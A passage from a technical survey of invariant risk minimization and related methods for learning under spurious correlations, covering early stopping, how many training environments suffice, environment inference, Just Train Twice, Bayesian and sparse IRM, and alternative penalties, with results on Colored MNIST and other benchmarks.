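|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.21 | 21.84 |
| 0.001 | No | 86.39 | 35.60 |
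| 0.01 | No | 65.29 | 49.78 |
| 0.1 | No | 50.47 | 50.44 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.20 | 41.92 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.61 | 50.69 |

Early stopping raised test accuracy by 6.3 points at the usual weight decay and by 0.9 points at ten times that value. These gains are small compared with what is possible, since a network trained on the same number of images without the spurious colour reached 67.0%. At the usual weight decay, early stopping reduced the share of predictions that follow the colour from about 55% to 44%, based on the same rough comparison between IRMv1 and that network as before.

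The paper does not state which data determined when to stop. If it was the test data, the gains are an optimistic estimate of what early stopping achieves. If it was held-out accuracy in the training environments, the criterion favoured models that rely on colour, and a better one might have produced larger gains. For their other experiments, Lin and colleagues report accuracy at the last training step and cite DomainBed for this practice, so the choice of stopping time does not affect those results.

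The run that stopped early at the usual weight decay had a training accuracy of 84.2%, well above the 75% ceiling, so its stopping criterion allowed a good deal of colour use or memorisation. But a run can stay below the ceiling and still fail. With a weight decay of 0.01, training accuracy was 65.3% and test accuracy only 49.8%. If the network had memorised nothing, these accuracies would mean that about a fifth of its predictions followed the colour and the rest were right only 60% of the time. With a weight decay of 0.1, accuracy on both sets was close to that of random guessing.

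### When to switch the penalty on

The best time to stop also depends on when the penalty starts to act. A heavy penalty from the first step tends to trap the network near the null predictor, so most experiments begin with ordinary training and then raise the penalty weight sharply. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel's *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021) used a modified version of the original IRM code, according to its GitHub repository. A Colored MNIST script mirrored on uithub raises the penalty weight to about 191,000 at step 190 of 501. Lin and colleagues raise theirs at step 200.

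The GitHub project *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the results, also produced the null predictor when the penalty was too heavy relative to the loss. Even with well-chosen settings, the results depended strongly on the random starting weights. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, raising the penalty suddenly and raising it gradually can both work, as long as training effectively begins as ERM.

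Zhang and colleagues studied the timing more systematically by pretraining networks on Colored MNIST with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs before applying one of nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx. For most of these methods, an epoch was a single step on all the data, so the switch at step 190 lies within this range. They tried five penalty weights for each method and chose the stopping epoch using test accuracy. All nine methods failed at every penalty weight without pretraining. When networks were pretrained, the results varied irregularly with the number of epochs, and too many could lower accuracy by more than 20%.

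With the best settings, IRMv1 reached 54.0% from a random start and 68.9% after pretraining, while V-REx reached 53.1% and 69.3%. A network trained without colour reached 72.1%. The figures after pretraining are the best of 625 combinations of penalty weight, pretraining length and stopping epoch, chosen on the test data, so they indicate what IRMv1 and V-REx can achieve if one already knows when to stop. Even ERM scored 27.3%, about 10 points more than in the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, and choosing settings on the test data probably explains part of the difference.

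Zhang and colleagues mapped the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST to see why the length of ERM pretraining matters. Both penalties are low near zero output, where randomly initialised networks start. Pretraining moves the network from this region towards the ERM solution, but the path from there to the invariant predictor often runs through a long, narrow valley or over a rise in the objective. Whether training finds a good path depends on where pretraining ends, and they call the effect of its length "essentially unpredictable".

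The switch also has to come before the network has memorised much of its training data. Switching at step 190 or 200 suits a network of width 390 trained on 50,000 images, but may be too late for a larger network with less data.

A training run needs a stopping rule even when it starts from the right solution. Zhang and colleagues initialised a network with weights learned from images without the spurious colour, then trained it on the coloured images with six methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy fell as training continued, because the networks came to rely more on colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak to enforce their constraints, or that a network that uses colour may still satisfy the constraints, as in the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues.

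## When can one stop adding or searching for environments?

Training for robustness is often a loop in which one trains a predictor, looks for an environment where it fails, adds that environment to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when one finds no further failure. IRM suggests a specific version of this rule: stopping when one classifier is optimal in every environment collected so far.

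A network that has memorised its training data passes this check trivially after retraining, even in the environment just added. To be useful, the check must be done before retraining, on fresh data from the new environment.

Even this check fails when shape and colour have both matched the label in every environment, as in version B of the earlier example. If the network learns the colour in the first environment, it also passes in the second, where the colour is again always right, and the loop stops after training on a single environment. Only an environment where the colour is sometimes wrong could restart the loop, and the constraint does not help to find one. Someone has to suspect the colour, or the predictor has to fail in use, before anyone knows to look for such an environment. This is a deduction from the definition of the constraint, and Arjovsky and colleagues do not analyse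 such a loop.

The check is more sensitive when the predictor makes some mistakes. If the colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the next, a colour classifier fitted to the first is underconfident in the second, and the loop continues. A predictor that has made no mistakes can fail the check only by starting to make them, which an ordinary accuracy test would also detect.

A predictor that fails in a share $f$ of all environments passes such tests in $k$ randomly drawn ones with probability $(1-f)^k$. Ten passes in a row are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with failure in up to 26% of environments. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 passes in a row. This calculation assumes random draws, but the hospitals that agree to share their data are rarely a random sample of all hospitals.

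### Theorem 9 and general position

Arjovsky and colleagues calculated how many environments are enough for linear predictors. In their Theorem 9, the label is $Y = Z_1\cdot\gamma + \epsilon$, where $Z_1$ holds the invariant features and the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. The $d$ inputs $X$ are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and spurious features $Z_2$, which may correlate with the noise in any way. Some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$, so there is an invariant predictor $v^*$ with $v^*\cdot X = Z_1\cdot\gamma$.

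Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. The training environments are in *linear general position* of degree $r$ if there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\epsilon^e\big]$$

span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The theorem states that a representation of rank $r$ that elicits an invariant predictor in such training environments also does so in all possible environments.

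The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared classifier is optimal in every training environment but the resulting predictor $v$ differs from $v^*$. Set $x = v - v^*$. The normal equations of least squares then imply that $\Phi$ maps each of the vectors above to zero. But a matrix of rank $r$ can map only $d - r$ dimensions to zero, and these vectors span more than that.

With 100 inputs, the formula requires more than 199 environments at rank 1, more than 100 at rank 10 and more than 52 at rank 50. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. They tested IRM on simulated data with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs, for which the formula requires more than 12 environments if the representation keeps the causal inputs. With three environments, IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants of the task. Arjovsky and colleagues could not find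 a version of general position for non-linear representations. The counterexample by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that a flexible representation can behave well in every training environment and still fail elsewhere.

### Perfect fits violate general position

General position also excludes the case in which several linear predictors fit perfectly. At least one of them, $v$, differs from $v^*$. Since its error is zero, $v\cdot X^e = Y^e = v^*\cdot X^e + \epsilon^e$, and therefore $(v - v^*)\cdot X^e = \epsilon^e$ in every environment. Multiplying by $X^e$ and averaging gives

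$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\epsilon^e\big] = 0.$$

For $x = v - v^*$, all the vectors in the definition are zero, so they span no dimensions and the general position assumption fails however many environments there are. Arjovsky and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their definition. So when general position holds, no linear predictor except the invariant one can have zero error in all the training environments.

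In version B, with both features coded as $\pm 1$, every entry of $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]$ is 1 and there is no noise. Multiplying this matrix by the vector $x = (-1, 1)$, which moves all the weight from shape to colour, gives zero in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that the matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so drawing matrices at random would practically never produce one. However, a rule of the data source may make colour match shape in every environment, and a random draw does not describe that case.

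The same algebra applies to averages over a training sample. Suppose there are 100 environments with ten examples each, and 2,000 input variables. Many linear predictors then fit all 1,000 examples exactly, so the sample violates the assumption even if the population satisfies it. Adding environments does not help until the total number of examples exceeds the number of input variables.

### The linear threshold

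Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper count of the environments needed for classification in their Gaussian model, where the $d_e$ spurious features have a different mean $\mu_e$ in each environment. When the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, the optimal invariant predictor is the solution of IRM if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk.

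For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for the label $+1$ are $(2, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other, with the signs reversed for the label $-1$. The sum of the two features, divided by $\sqrt2$, has a mean of 2.12 for the label $+1$ in both environments. Its best classifier is therefore the same in both and has an error of 1.7%, compared with 15.9% for a single invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. If the spurious means change sign at test time, the error of the classifier based on the sum rises to 98.3%.

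When the variances are equal, this trick works only if a straight line passes through all the means but not through the origin. Such a line usually exists for two means in a plane, but not for three. For instance, a third environment with mean $(1, 1)$ would lower the mean of the combined feature to 1.41 and change its best classifier. With $d_e$ features, the line becomes a flat surface of dimension $d_e - 1$, which can pass through $d_e$ points but usually not through $d_e + 1$.

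Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with fewer environments than the threshold, a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where the combined spurious feature is informative enough. In their simulations, such a predictor remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

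In this model, testing the current solution on each new environment before retraining should show when to stop, given unlimited data. A solution found with too few environments will usually fail in the next one, while the invariant predictor passes in all of them. But this process might need hundreds of environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real problems to have far more spurious features than environments.

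### Iterative feature matching

A different method can manage with far fewer environments if the data meet stronger assumptions. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, keep the linear Gaussian model but add a random component to the covariances of the spurious features in each environment. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the training environments into separate groups.
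2. In the first group, look for projections of the inputs whose covariances, given the label, are the same in every environment. Keep the one with the most dimensions.
3. Repeat this on the projected inputs with the next group, until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

The invariant features survive every round because their distribution given the label never changes. A combination of spurious features may match by chance within one group, but it is unlikely to match again in a fresh one. Each round can therefore halve the number of spurious dimensions with a group whose size hardly depends on that number. For five invariant features, and as many inputs as features, the requirements compare as follows:

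| Result | 100 spurious features | 1,000 spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 9, at rank 5 | More than 121 environments | More than 1,201 environments |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, for IRM | More than 100 environments | More than 1,000 environments |
| Chen and colleagues, for feature matching | About 7 rounds | About 10 rounds |

Chen and colleagues show that even with random covariances, ERM and IRM can fail when there are no more environments than spurious features. In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features and between 3 and 15 environments, feature matching had the highest test accuracy. But its guarantee covers only linear mixtures, and the algorithm needs the number of invariant features as an input to decide when to stop.

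The matching step doesn't use the loss, so a good fit doesn't weaken it. It still can't solve version B, because shape and colour have the same covariances in every environment. Each round therefore keeps both dimensions, and the algorithm never gets down to one. The assumption of random covariances excludes this case, much as the general position assumption does in Theorem 9.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

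When no environment labels exist, one can search for informative environments within the data already collected. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turn the IRM penalty around for this purpose:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and hold it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
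3. Draw a division of the data from these probabilities.
4. Train a new model on the two inferred environments with IRM or group DRO, the method that minimises the worst group's loss.

If the reference model uses only the colour, the division that violates invariance most separates the pictures whose colour matches the label from the rest. In the original environments of Colored MNIST, the label is 1 for 10% of green pictures in one and 20% in the other. After the new division, these shares are 0% and 100%, so the evidence against the colour is much stronger. The shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments.

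Creager and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments. The task is to detect toxicity, and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups.

| Task | ERM | Inferred environments | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

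On Colored MNIST the inferred environments did slightly better than the original ones, though the standard deviations were between two and three points.

The method depends on which mistakes the reference model makes. With 10% label noise, ERM on coloured digits predicts from the shape. Dividing the data by ERM's mistakes gives one environment where the shape is always right and another where it is always wrong, while the colour is right 85% of the time in both. IRM would then keep the colour and discard the shape. In the experiments, the method failed when label noise was below 10%, and it matched or beat IRM with the original environments only when noise was above 20%. When Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, the method did well at every noise level. Arjovsky and colleagues had already warned that dividing a dataset by arbitrary variables can destroy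 the invariance one is looking for.

A reference model that fits its training data perfectly is also useless, because its IRM penalty is zero, or almost zero under cross-entropy, for every division of the data. Step 2 then has nothing informative to maximise.

This matters in practice because the ERM model reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds. Creager and colleagues found that reference models worked better on this dataset when they were not fully trained. They suspect that networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early in training. They leave open how to choose a reference model in general, but suggest using validation data that contain the kind of change expected at test time.

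### Just Train Twice

A simpler method uses the mistakes directly. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed in two stages:

1. Train an identification model by ERM for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
2. Train a final model by ERM on a dataset that contains each example from the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.

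On Colored MNIST, a first model that predicts the label from colour would misclassify the 15% of pictures whose colour does not match the label. Including each of these about 5.7 times in the new dataset would make colour match the label in half of it, so colour would no longer help to predict the label.

Test accuracies in the worst group, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
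|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice does not need a group label for every training example, as group DRO does in these experiments. On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but its average accuracy was 4.2% lower than that of the best method on each dataset. On CivilComments, balancing the two labels worked about as well as group DRO.

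The error set does not have to be precise. On Waterbirds it contained roughly 260 images, including 49 of the 56 training images (87.5%) from the worst group, water birds on land. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, the worst group's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The proportions of the groups therefore seem to matter more than the particular images.

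The length $T$ of the first stage matters because an identification model that fits its training data perfectly leaves the error set empty, which reduces the second stage to ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues chose the $T$ that gave the final model the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. On Waterbirds, the method worked well with $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and worse when $T$ was much shorter or longer.

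This choice requires group labels in the validation set, so someone must know the shortcut. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, accuracy in the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. However, few labels are needed. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, but with half as many, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

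One could also look for the first model's mistakes on data it was not trained on, where memorisation does not hide them. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) splits the data in a related way, training the feature extractor on one part and the final classification layer on another. The method still uses group labels, at least for validation.

In version B, the colour always predicts the label correctly, so dividing or reweighting the pictures cannot show that colour is unreliable. Fresh data and a shorter first stage therefore do not help.

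### Repeating the search

Both methods search for failures only once. Liu and colleagues tested whether repeating the search helps on Waterbirds by recomputing the error set from the final model's mistakes at regular intervals. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, 86.8% every 30 and 88.6% every 50, compared with 86.7% for the standard method. They conclude that the error set should stay fixed, but the results count only against frequent updates, since updating every 50 epochs did slightly better than the standard method.

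*CVaR DRO*, an earlier method, repeats the search at every step. It minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction of the training data, which amounts to an adversarial search over all subsets of a given size. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected examples kept changing, between 1% and 10%, whereas its share of the error set in Just Train Twice was a constant 19%. The worst group's accuracy was 75.9% with CVaR DRO and 86.7% with Just Train Twice.

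Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between inferring environments and training the invariant model, but found no benefit. One difficulty is that the model should be invariant across all the environments found so far, not just the latest pair. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) also alternates the updates, and its invariant model passes information about the invariant features to the network that infers the environments. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) applies environment inference to data that arrive in sequence, and reports that this makes invariant learning possible with a single original environment.

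Stopping a repeated search for environments when the error set is empty would be a poor rule for a large network, because memorising the training data also empties the set.

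## How can the constraint be kept informative in large models?

When a network memorises its training data, one classifier brings the loss to zero in every environment. The usual penalties depend on the features only through that loss, so they also go to zero. The proposed fixes average over many classifiers, limit what the network can fit, apply the constraint to other data, or rewrite the penalty.

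### Bayesian IRM

Bayesian methods start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over a classifier's possible weights, and update it with data to get a *posterior*. Weights that fit the data well become more probable, but limited data leaves a range of weights plausible.

Lin and colleagues apply this idea to the classifier on top of the representation. Let $L_e(w)$ be the total loss of classifier $w$ on the data from environment $e$, let $q$ be the posterior given the pooled data, and let $q_e$ be the posterior given the data from environment $e$ alone. Written as a minimisation, Bayesian IRM solves

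$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[L_e(w)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[L_e(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_e}[L_e(w)]\big) \Big).$$

This has the same form as InvRat, which compares a shared classifier with a separate one for each environment, except that distributions replace the single classifiers. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Approximate $q$ by a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each weight, chosen to fit the pooled data while staying close to the prior.
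2. Obtain $q_e$ by moving the mean of $q$ one gradient step towards a better fit in environment $e$.
3. Draw random classifiers from $q$ and $q_e$, using the same random numbers for both so that most of the sampling error cancels in the difference.
4. Change the representation to lower the objective.

Only the classifier is random, so the extra computation is moderate. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18.

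This penalty does not vanish when the network has memorised its training data, because the prior keeps the most probable weights different in each environment. Suppose a representation for Colored MNIST has two features: the colour, and a memory feature that marks the training pictures whose colour misleads. Each environment has 1,000 pictures, and the colour is wrong for 20% of them in the first and 10% in the second. With large enough weights, one classifier fits both samples as closely as we like, which leaves IRMv1 and InvRat almost nothing to penalise. A standard normal prior makes such large weights improbable, so the most probable weights depend on how often a picture needs the memory feature. They give the memorised pictures a margin of 3.25 in the first environment, 2.59 in the second, and 2.98 when the data are pooled.

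If we use these most probable weights in place of the full distributions, and count the prior once per environment as Lin and colleagues do, the penalty summed over both environments is about 0.18. A network that reads the digit and memorises its mistakes needs the memory feature for 25% of the pictures in each environment, so the weights agree and the penalty is zero. Bayesian IRM can therefore distinguish two networks that both fit their training data, which the earlier penalties cannot do.

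The penalty can still become very small. Because losses are never negative, the penalty in an environment is at most the average loss of the shared classifiers there, and a network can lower that average without becoming invariant. It can do this by enlarging its features, since the prior restricts only the classifier's weights. In the example, making the features ten times as large reduces the penalty to below 0.01. Weight decay on the rest of the network works against such growth.

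In their experiments, Lin and colleagues obtained these test accuracies, in per cent, where the oracle is again a network trained without the spurious feature:

| Task | Oracle | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 images | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Colored MNIST, 10,000 images | 67.0 | 35.6 | 66.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 5,000 images | 64.2 | 26.2 | 60.0 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 85.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
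| CifarMnist (photographs joined to digits) | 83.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |

With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM almost matched the oracle. Its accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 63.5% as the network's width grew from 64 to 1,024, while V-REx lost 23 points. The penalty and the share of predictions that changed with the colour fell towards zero together. Randomness in the classifier is not enough by itself, since DILU, which also uses a distribution of classifiers, reached 43.1%. DILU matches the outputs of examples with the same label, and Lin and colleagues explain that when labels are noisy, this can force together pictures from different classes.

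With 10,000 images, the Bayesian IRM network classified 66.7% of its training images correctly, compared with 86.4% for IRMv1, so it had memorised very little. The experiment shows that Bayesian IRM can stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly, but it does not test whether the method would lead to the right network among those that fit perfectly.

The method also helps when there is no memorisation. In the linear regression with four inputs and 500 examples, its test error was 3.86, compared with 13.75 for IRMv1 and about 1 for the oracle, probably because a posterior takes sampling error into account. The advantage was much smaller in a comparison by Yoshida and Slavakis using ResNet-18. Bayesian IRM reached 66.5% on Colored MNIST and IRMv1 reached 64.7%, while their averages over four datasets were 68.8% and 68.2%.

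### Sparse IRM

Another way to keep the loss above zero is to leave the network too little capacity to memorise the training data. Early stopping and weight decay do this indirectly, with modest gains on Colored MNIST. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of weights in use.

Their theory concerns a linear model with invariant features, spurious features and random features that contain only noise. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them reaches zero loss, so the IRM objective does not favour the invariant ones. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero loss without any invariant feature. Neither result depends on how the environments differ, so better environments would not help.

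Limiting the number of features the model can select to $K$ keeps the constraint informative. When $K$ equals the number of invariant features, any other selection of at most $K$ features leaves out an invariant one, so it fits worse or violates the constraint. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, with this limit, IRM finds the invariant features once the number of examples exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the total number of features.

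For neural networks, the method attaches a mask $m_i$ of 0 or 1 to each weight of the representation and requires $\sum_i m_i \le K$. Searching over all masks is infeasible, so training instead learns the probability that each weight is switched on, together with the weights themselves. The limit applies from the start of training. Pruning afterwards can fail because the network may already rely on spurious and random features, and pruning then permanently removes the invariant ones.

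With 50,000 Colored MNIST images, Zhou and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Width | Sparse ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1, pruned after training | Sparse IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15.0 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| 160 | 20.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| 390 | 23.4 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| 640 | 23.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 74.5 |

IRMv1 got worse beyond width 160, while Sparse IRM kept improving. Sparsity without the IRM penalty left the network far below chance, so the gain comes from combining sparsity with the penalty. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the colour from the learned representation, using pictures whose colour was unrelated to the label. It was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's representation and 50% of the time with Sparse IRM's, which is chance.

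On ResNet-18, Sparse IRM raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.4% for objects on coloured backgrounds, close to the oracle's 87.9%. On CifarMnist, it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.9%, which is 20 points below the oracle. Both results are better than Bayesian IRM's.

The theory needed a correction. Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the 2022 proof mixes up quantities from the sample with quantities from the population. It also omits an error term that arises when a selection of features can't express the best prediction. In their own analysis, a sufficient number of examples per environment is of the order

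$$\mathrm{poly}(d_{\text{inv}})\,\log\frac{|E|\,d}{\delta},$$

where $d_{\text{inv}}$ is the number of invariant features, $d$ the total number of features, $|E|$ the number of environments and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The useless features still enter only through a logarithm. The invariant ones enter through a polynomial.

This result assumes that all selections of the right size are compared. If five of 1,000 features are invariant, there are about eight trillion such selections. Du and Banerjee therefore use *iterative hard thresholding* on the network's last layer, which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the IRMv1 objective, keeps the $s$ largest weights and sets the others to zero. On photographs joined to digits, this reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the 2022 method, 52.9% for IRMv1 and 77.9% for the oracle. It added 4% to the training time of ERM,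 while the 2022 method added 23%. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, the 2022 method did better, with 65.2% against 63.0%.

The training accuracies on that ten-class task are hard to reconcile with the explanation that sparsity prevents memorisation. The oracle classified 73% of its training images correctly, IRMv1 71%, hard thresholding 81% and the 2022 method 92%. Both sparse networks had fitted more of their training labels than can be predicted from the digit alone, yet they still did better than IRMv1 at test. In the experiment with photographs, Du and Banerjee removed only 12% of the weights, whereas the theorem describes a much stricter selection, with no more features than there are invariant ones. So sparsity helped in these experiments, but the reason is less clear than the theory suggests. The right value of $s$ is also unknown in advance, and Du and Banerjee chose it by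 a grid search on each dataset.

### Retraining the last layer

A network can memorise its training pictures and still contain features that recognise the digit. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use such features in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They keep the representation ERM learned and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

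The same separation could make the IRM penalty informative again, provided the last layer is trained on data that were not used to train the representation. Memory features respond to particular training pictures, so they don't help with new ones. By Cover's estimate of about two examples per weight, a last layer on 512 features can fit arbitrary labels on only about 1,000 examples, so its loss will stay well above zero when it is trained on 5,000 held-out pictures with 25% label noise. Refitting the layer on the original training data would not work, because the memory features already separate those examples.

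Held-out data alone would not remove the shortcut, because ERM on new pictures from the Colored MNIST environments still relies on the colour. Balancing the data corrects this but requires knowing that the colour is the problem. The IRM penalty needs only the environment labels, and with a large enough $\lambda$ it makes the last layer rely on the digit instead. The two-stage algorithm of Wald and colleagues works on the same principle and fits only two numbers in its second stage.

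A last layer cannot recover a feature that the representation has discarded. If the representation is good, the penalty may also make little difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen features of tissue images from several hospitals, IRMv1 and ERM differed by half a point or less.

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, report a much larger difference on celebrity portraits. They trained a small network on 512 features from a pre-trained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles, which they had deliberately correlated with gender. Worst-case accuracy was 80.8% with IRM and 62.1% with ERM. But ERM's training accuracy was only 63.8%, and its results varied by 14 points between runs. ERM training apparently failed in some runs, which makes it a poor baseline for judging IRM.

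### Distribution extrapolation

Changing the formula of the penalty would be the simplest repair, since it needs no prior, sparsity limit or extra data. Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X^e), Y^e)\big)^2\Big].$$

This quantity is linear in the data distribution, as the risk is, so the extrapolation behind V-REx applies to it. Yoshida and Slavakis propose two penalties. One takes the largest weighted combination of the $J_e$, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative, to imitate environments more extreme than those in training. The other adds up the $J_e$ and their variance:

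$$C_v(\Phi) = \sum_e J_e(\Phi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[J_e(\Phi)\big].$$

Squaring before averaging prevents overconfidence on some inputs from cancelling underconfidence on others. Such cancellation lets the colour-using predictor in the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues pass the IRM test. But squaring first also penalises label noise. On Colored MNIST, the digit predictor with 75% confidence has $J_e = 0.226$ in each environment, while the null predictor has $J_e = 0$. With $\lambda = 1$ and two environments, the objective per environment is already higher for this digit predictor (0.789) than for the null predictor (0.693). The sum in $C_v$ therefore favours less confident predictions, and it is the variance that detects the use of colour.

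### Total variation

Lai and Wang start from *total variation*, a measure of how much a function changes over its whole domain. Under certain conditions, the IRM penalty is a total variation of the risk with respect to the classifier, in a form that averages squared gradients. Image processing commonly uses a form that averages the lengths of the gradients, which removes noise while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang use this second form instead and square the result, which they expect to give a risk that stays constant over ranges of environments.

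For gradients $g_e$ in $|E|$ environments, the old and new penalties satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\cdot\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e g_e^2 \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e |g_e|\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e g_e^2.$$

With two environments, the new penalty is thus between 0.5 and 1 times the old one. Both are zero for exactly the same predictors, so the new penalty can't detect a shortcut that the old one misses.

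### The new penalties at zero loss

The argument that the IRM penalty is zero at zero loss applies to single examples as well as to averages, so all the new penalties also vanish at a perfect fit. For the Colored MNIST predictors used before, where the networks with memory give outputs of $+5$ or $-5$, the values on the training data are:

| Predictor | IRM penalty, average | Total-variation penalty | Average $J_e$ | Variance of $J_e$ |
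|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, 85% confidence | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.384 | 0.011 |
| Digit, 75% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.226 | 0 |
| Colour plus memory | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Digit plus memory | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

No column distinguishes the last two rows. But $J_e$ can fall more slowly than the IRM penalty before the fit is perfect. If one picture in a hundred has a gradient of 1 and the others have a gradient of 0, the IRM penalty is 0.0001 and $J_e$ is 0.01. This may explain an observation by Yoshida and Slavakis on Colored MNIST. In the last 50 epochs, IRMv1 brought its penalty close to zero, while the networks trained with the new penalties kept a larger IRM penalty and did better at test time.

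Their gains were clearest in a linear regression with only ten weights, where the extrapolated penalty reduced the error on the invariant weights by 29% to 72%. On image datasets with ResNet-18, the version that increases the variance improved IRMv1's accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1% on Colored MNIST, but by half a point or less on the other three datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM did slightly better than either method.

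The gains from total variation were also small on the portraits, where worst-case accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.2%. For models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on the prices of houses built later, the new penalty almost halved IRM's squared error, from 0.82 to 0.44. ERM's error was also 0.44, so the new penalty only removed the error that the old one had added.

Lai and Wang also prove that their method minimises the worst risk over all possible environments only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ varies with the representation and the training environments cover all the possible ones. A variable $\lambda$ does not help at a perfect fit, because the penalty is zero there and multiplying it by any finite $\lambda$ still gives zero. Requiring the training set to cover every environment gives up much of the original aim, which was to do well in unsampled environments. Lai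 and Wang suggest enlarging the training set with combinations of the available environments.

### Invariance in language models

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) proposes invariance as a test of truth for language models. Training makes a model's output probable given its data, but a falsehood repeated often enough in the data becomes probable too. If a training corpus repeatedly contained the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, a well-trained model would output the same claim. A reader would notice that newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers all contradict that one source. Lopez-Paz treats such independent sources as environments and trusts a statement when it holds in all of them.

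Lopez-Paz, a co-inventor of IRM, concedes that the evidence for its superiority over ERM was limited. He says this is partly because a single label per example gives too little information to identify an invariant mechanism.

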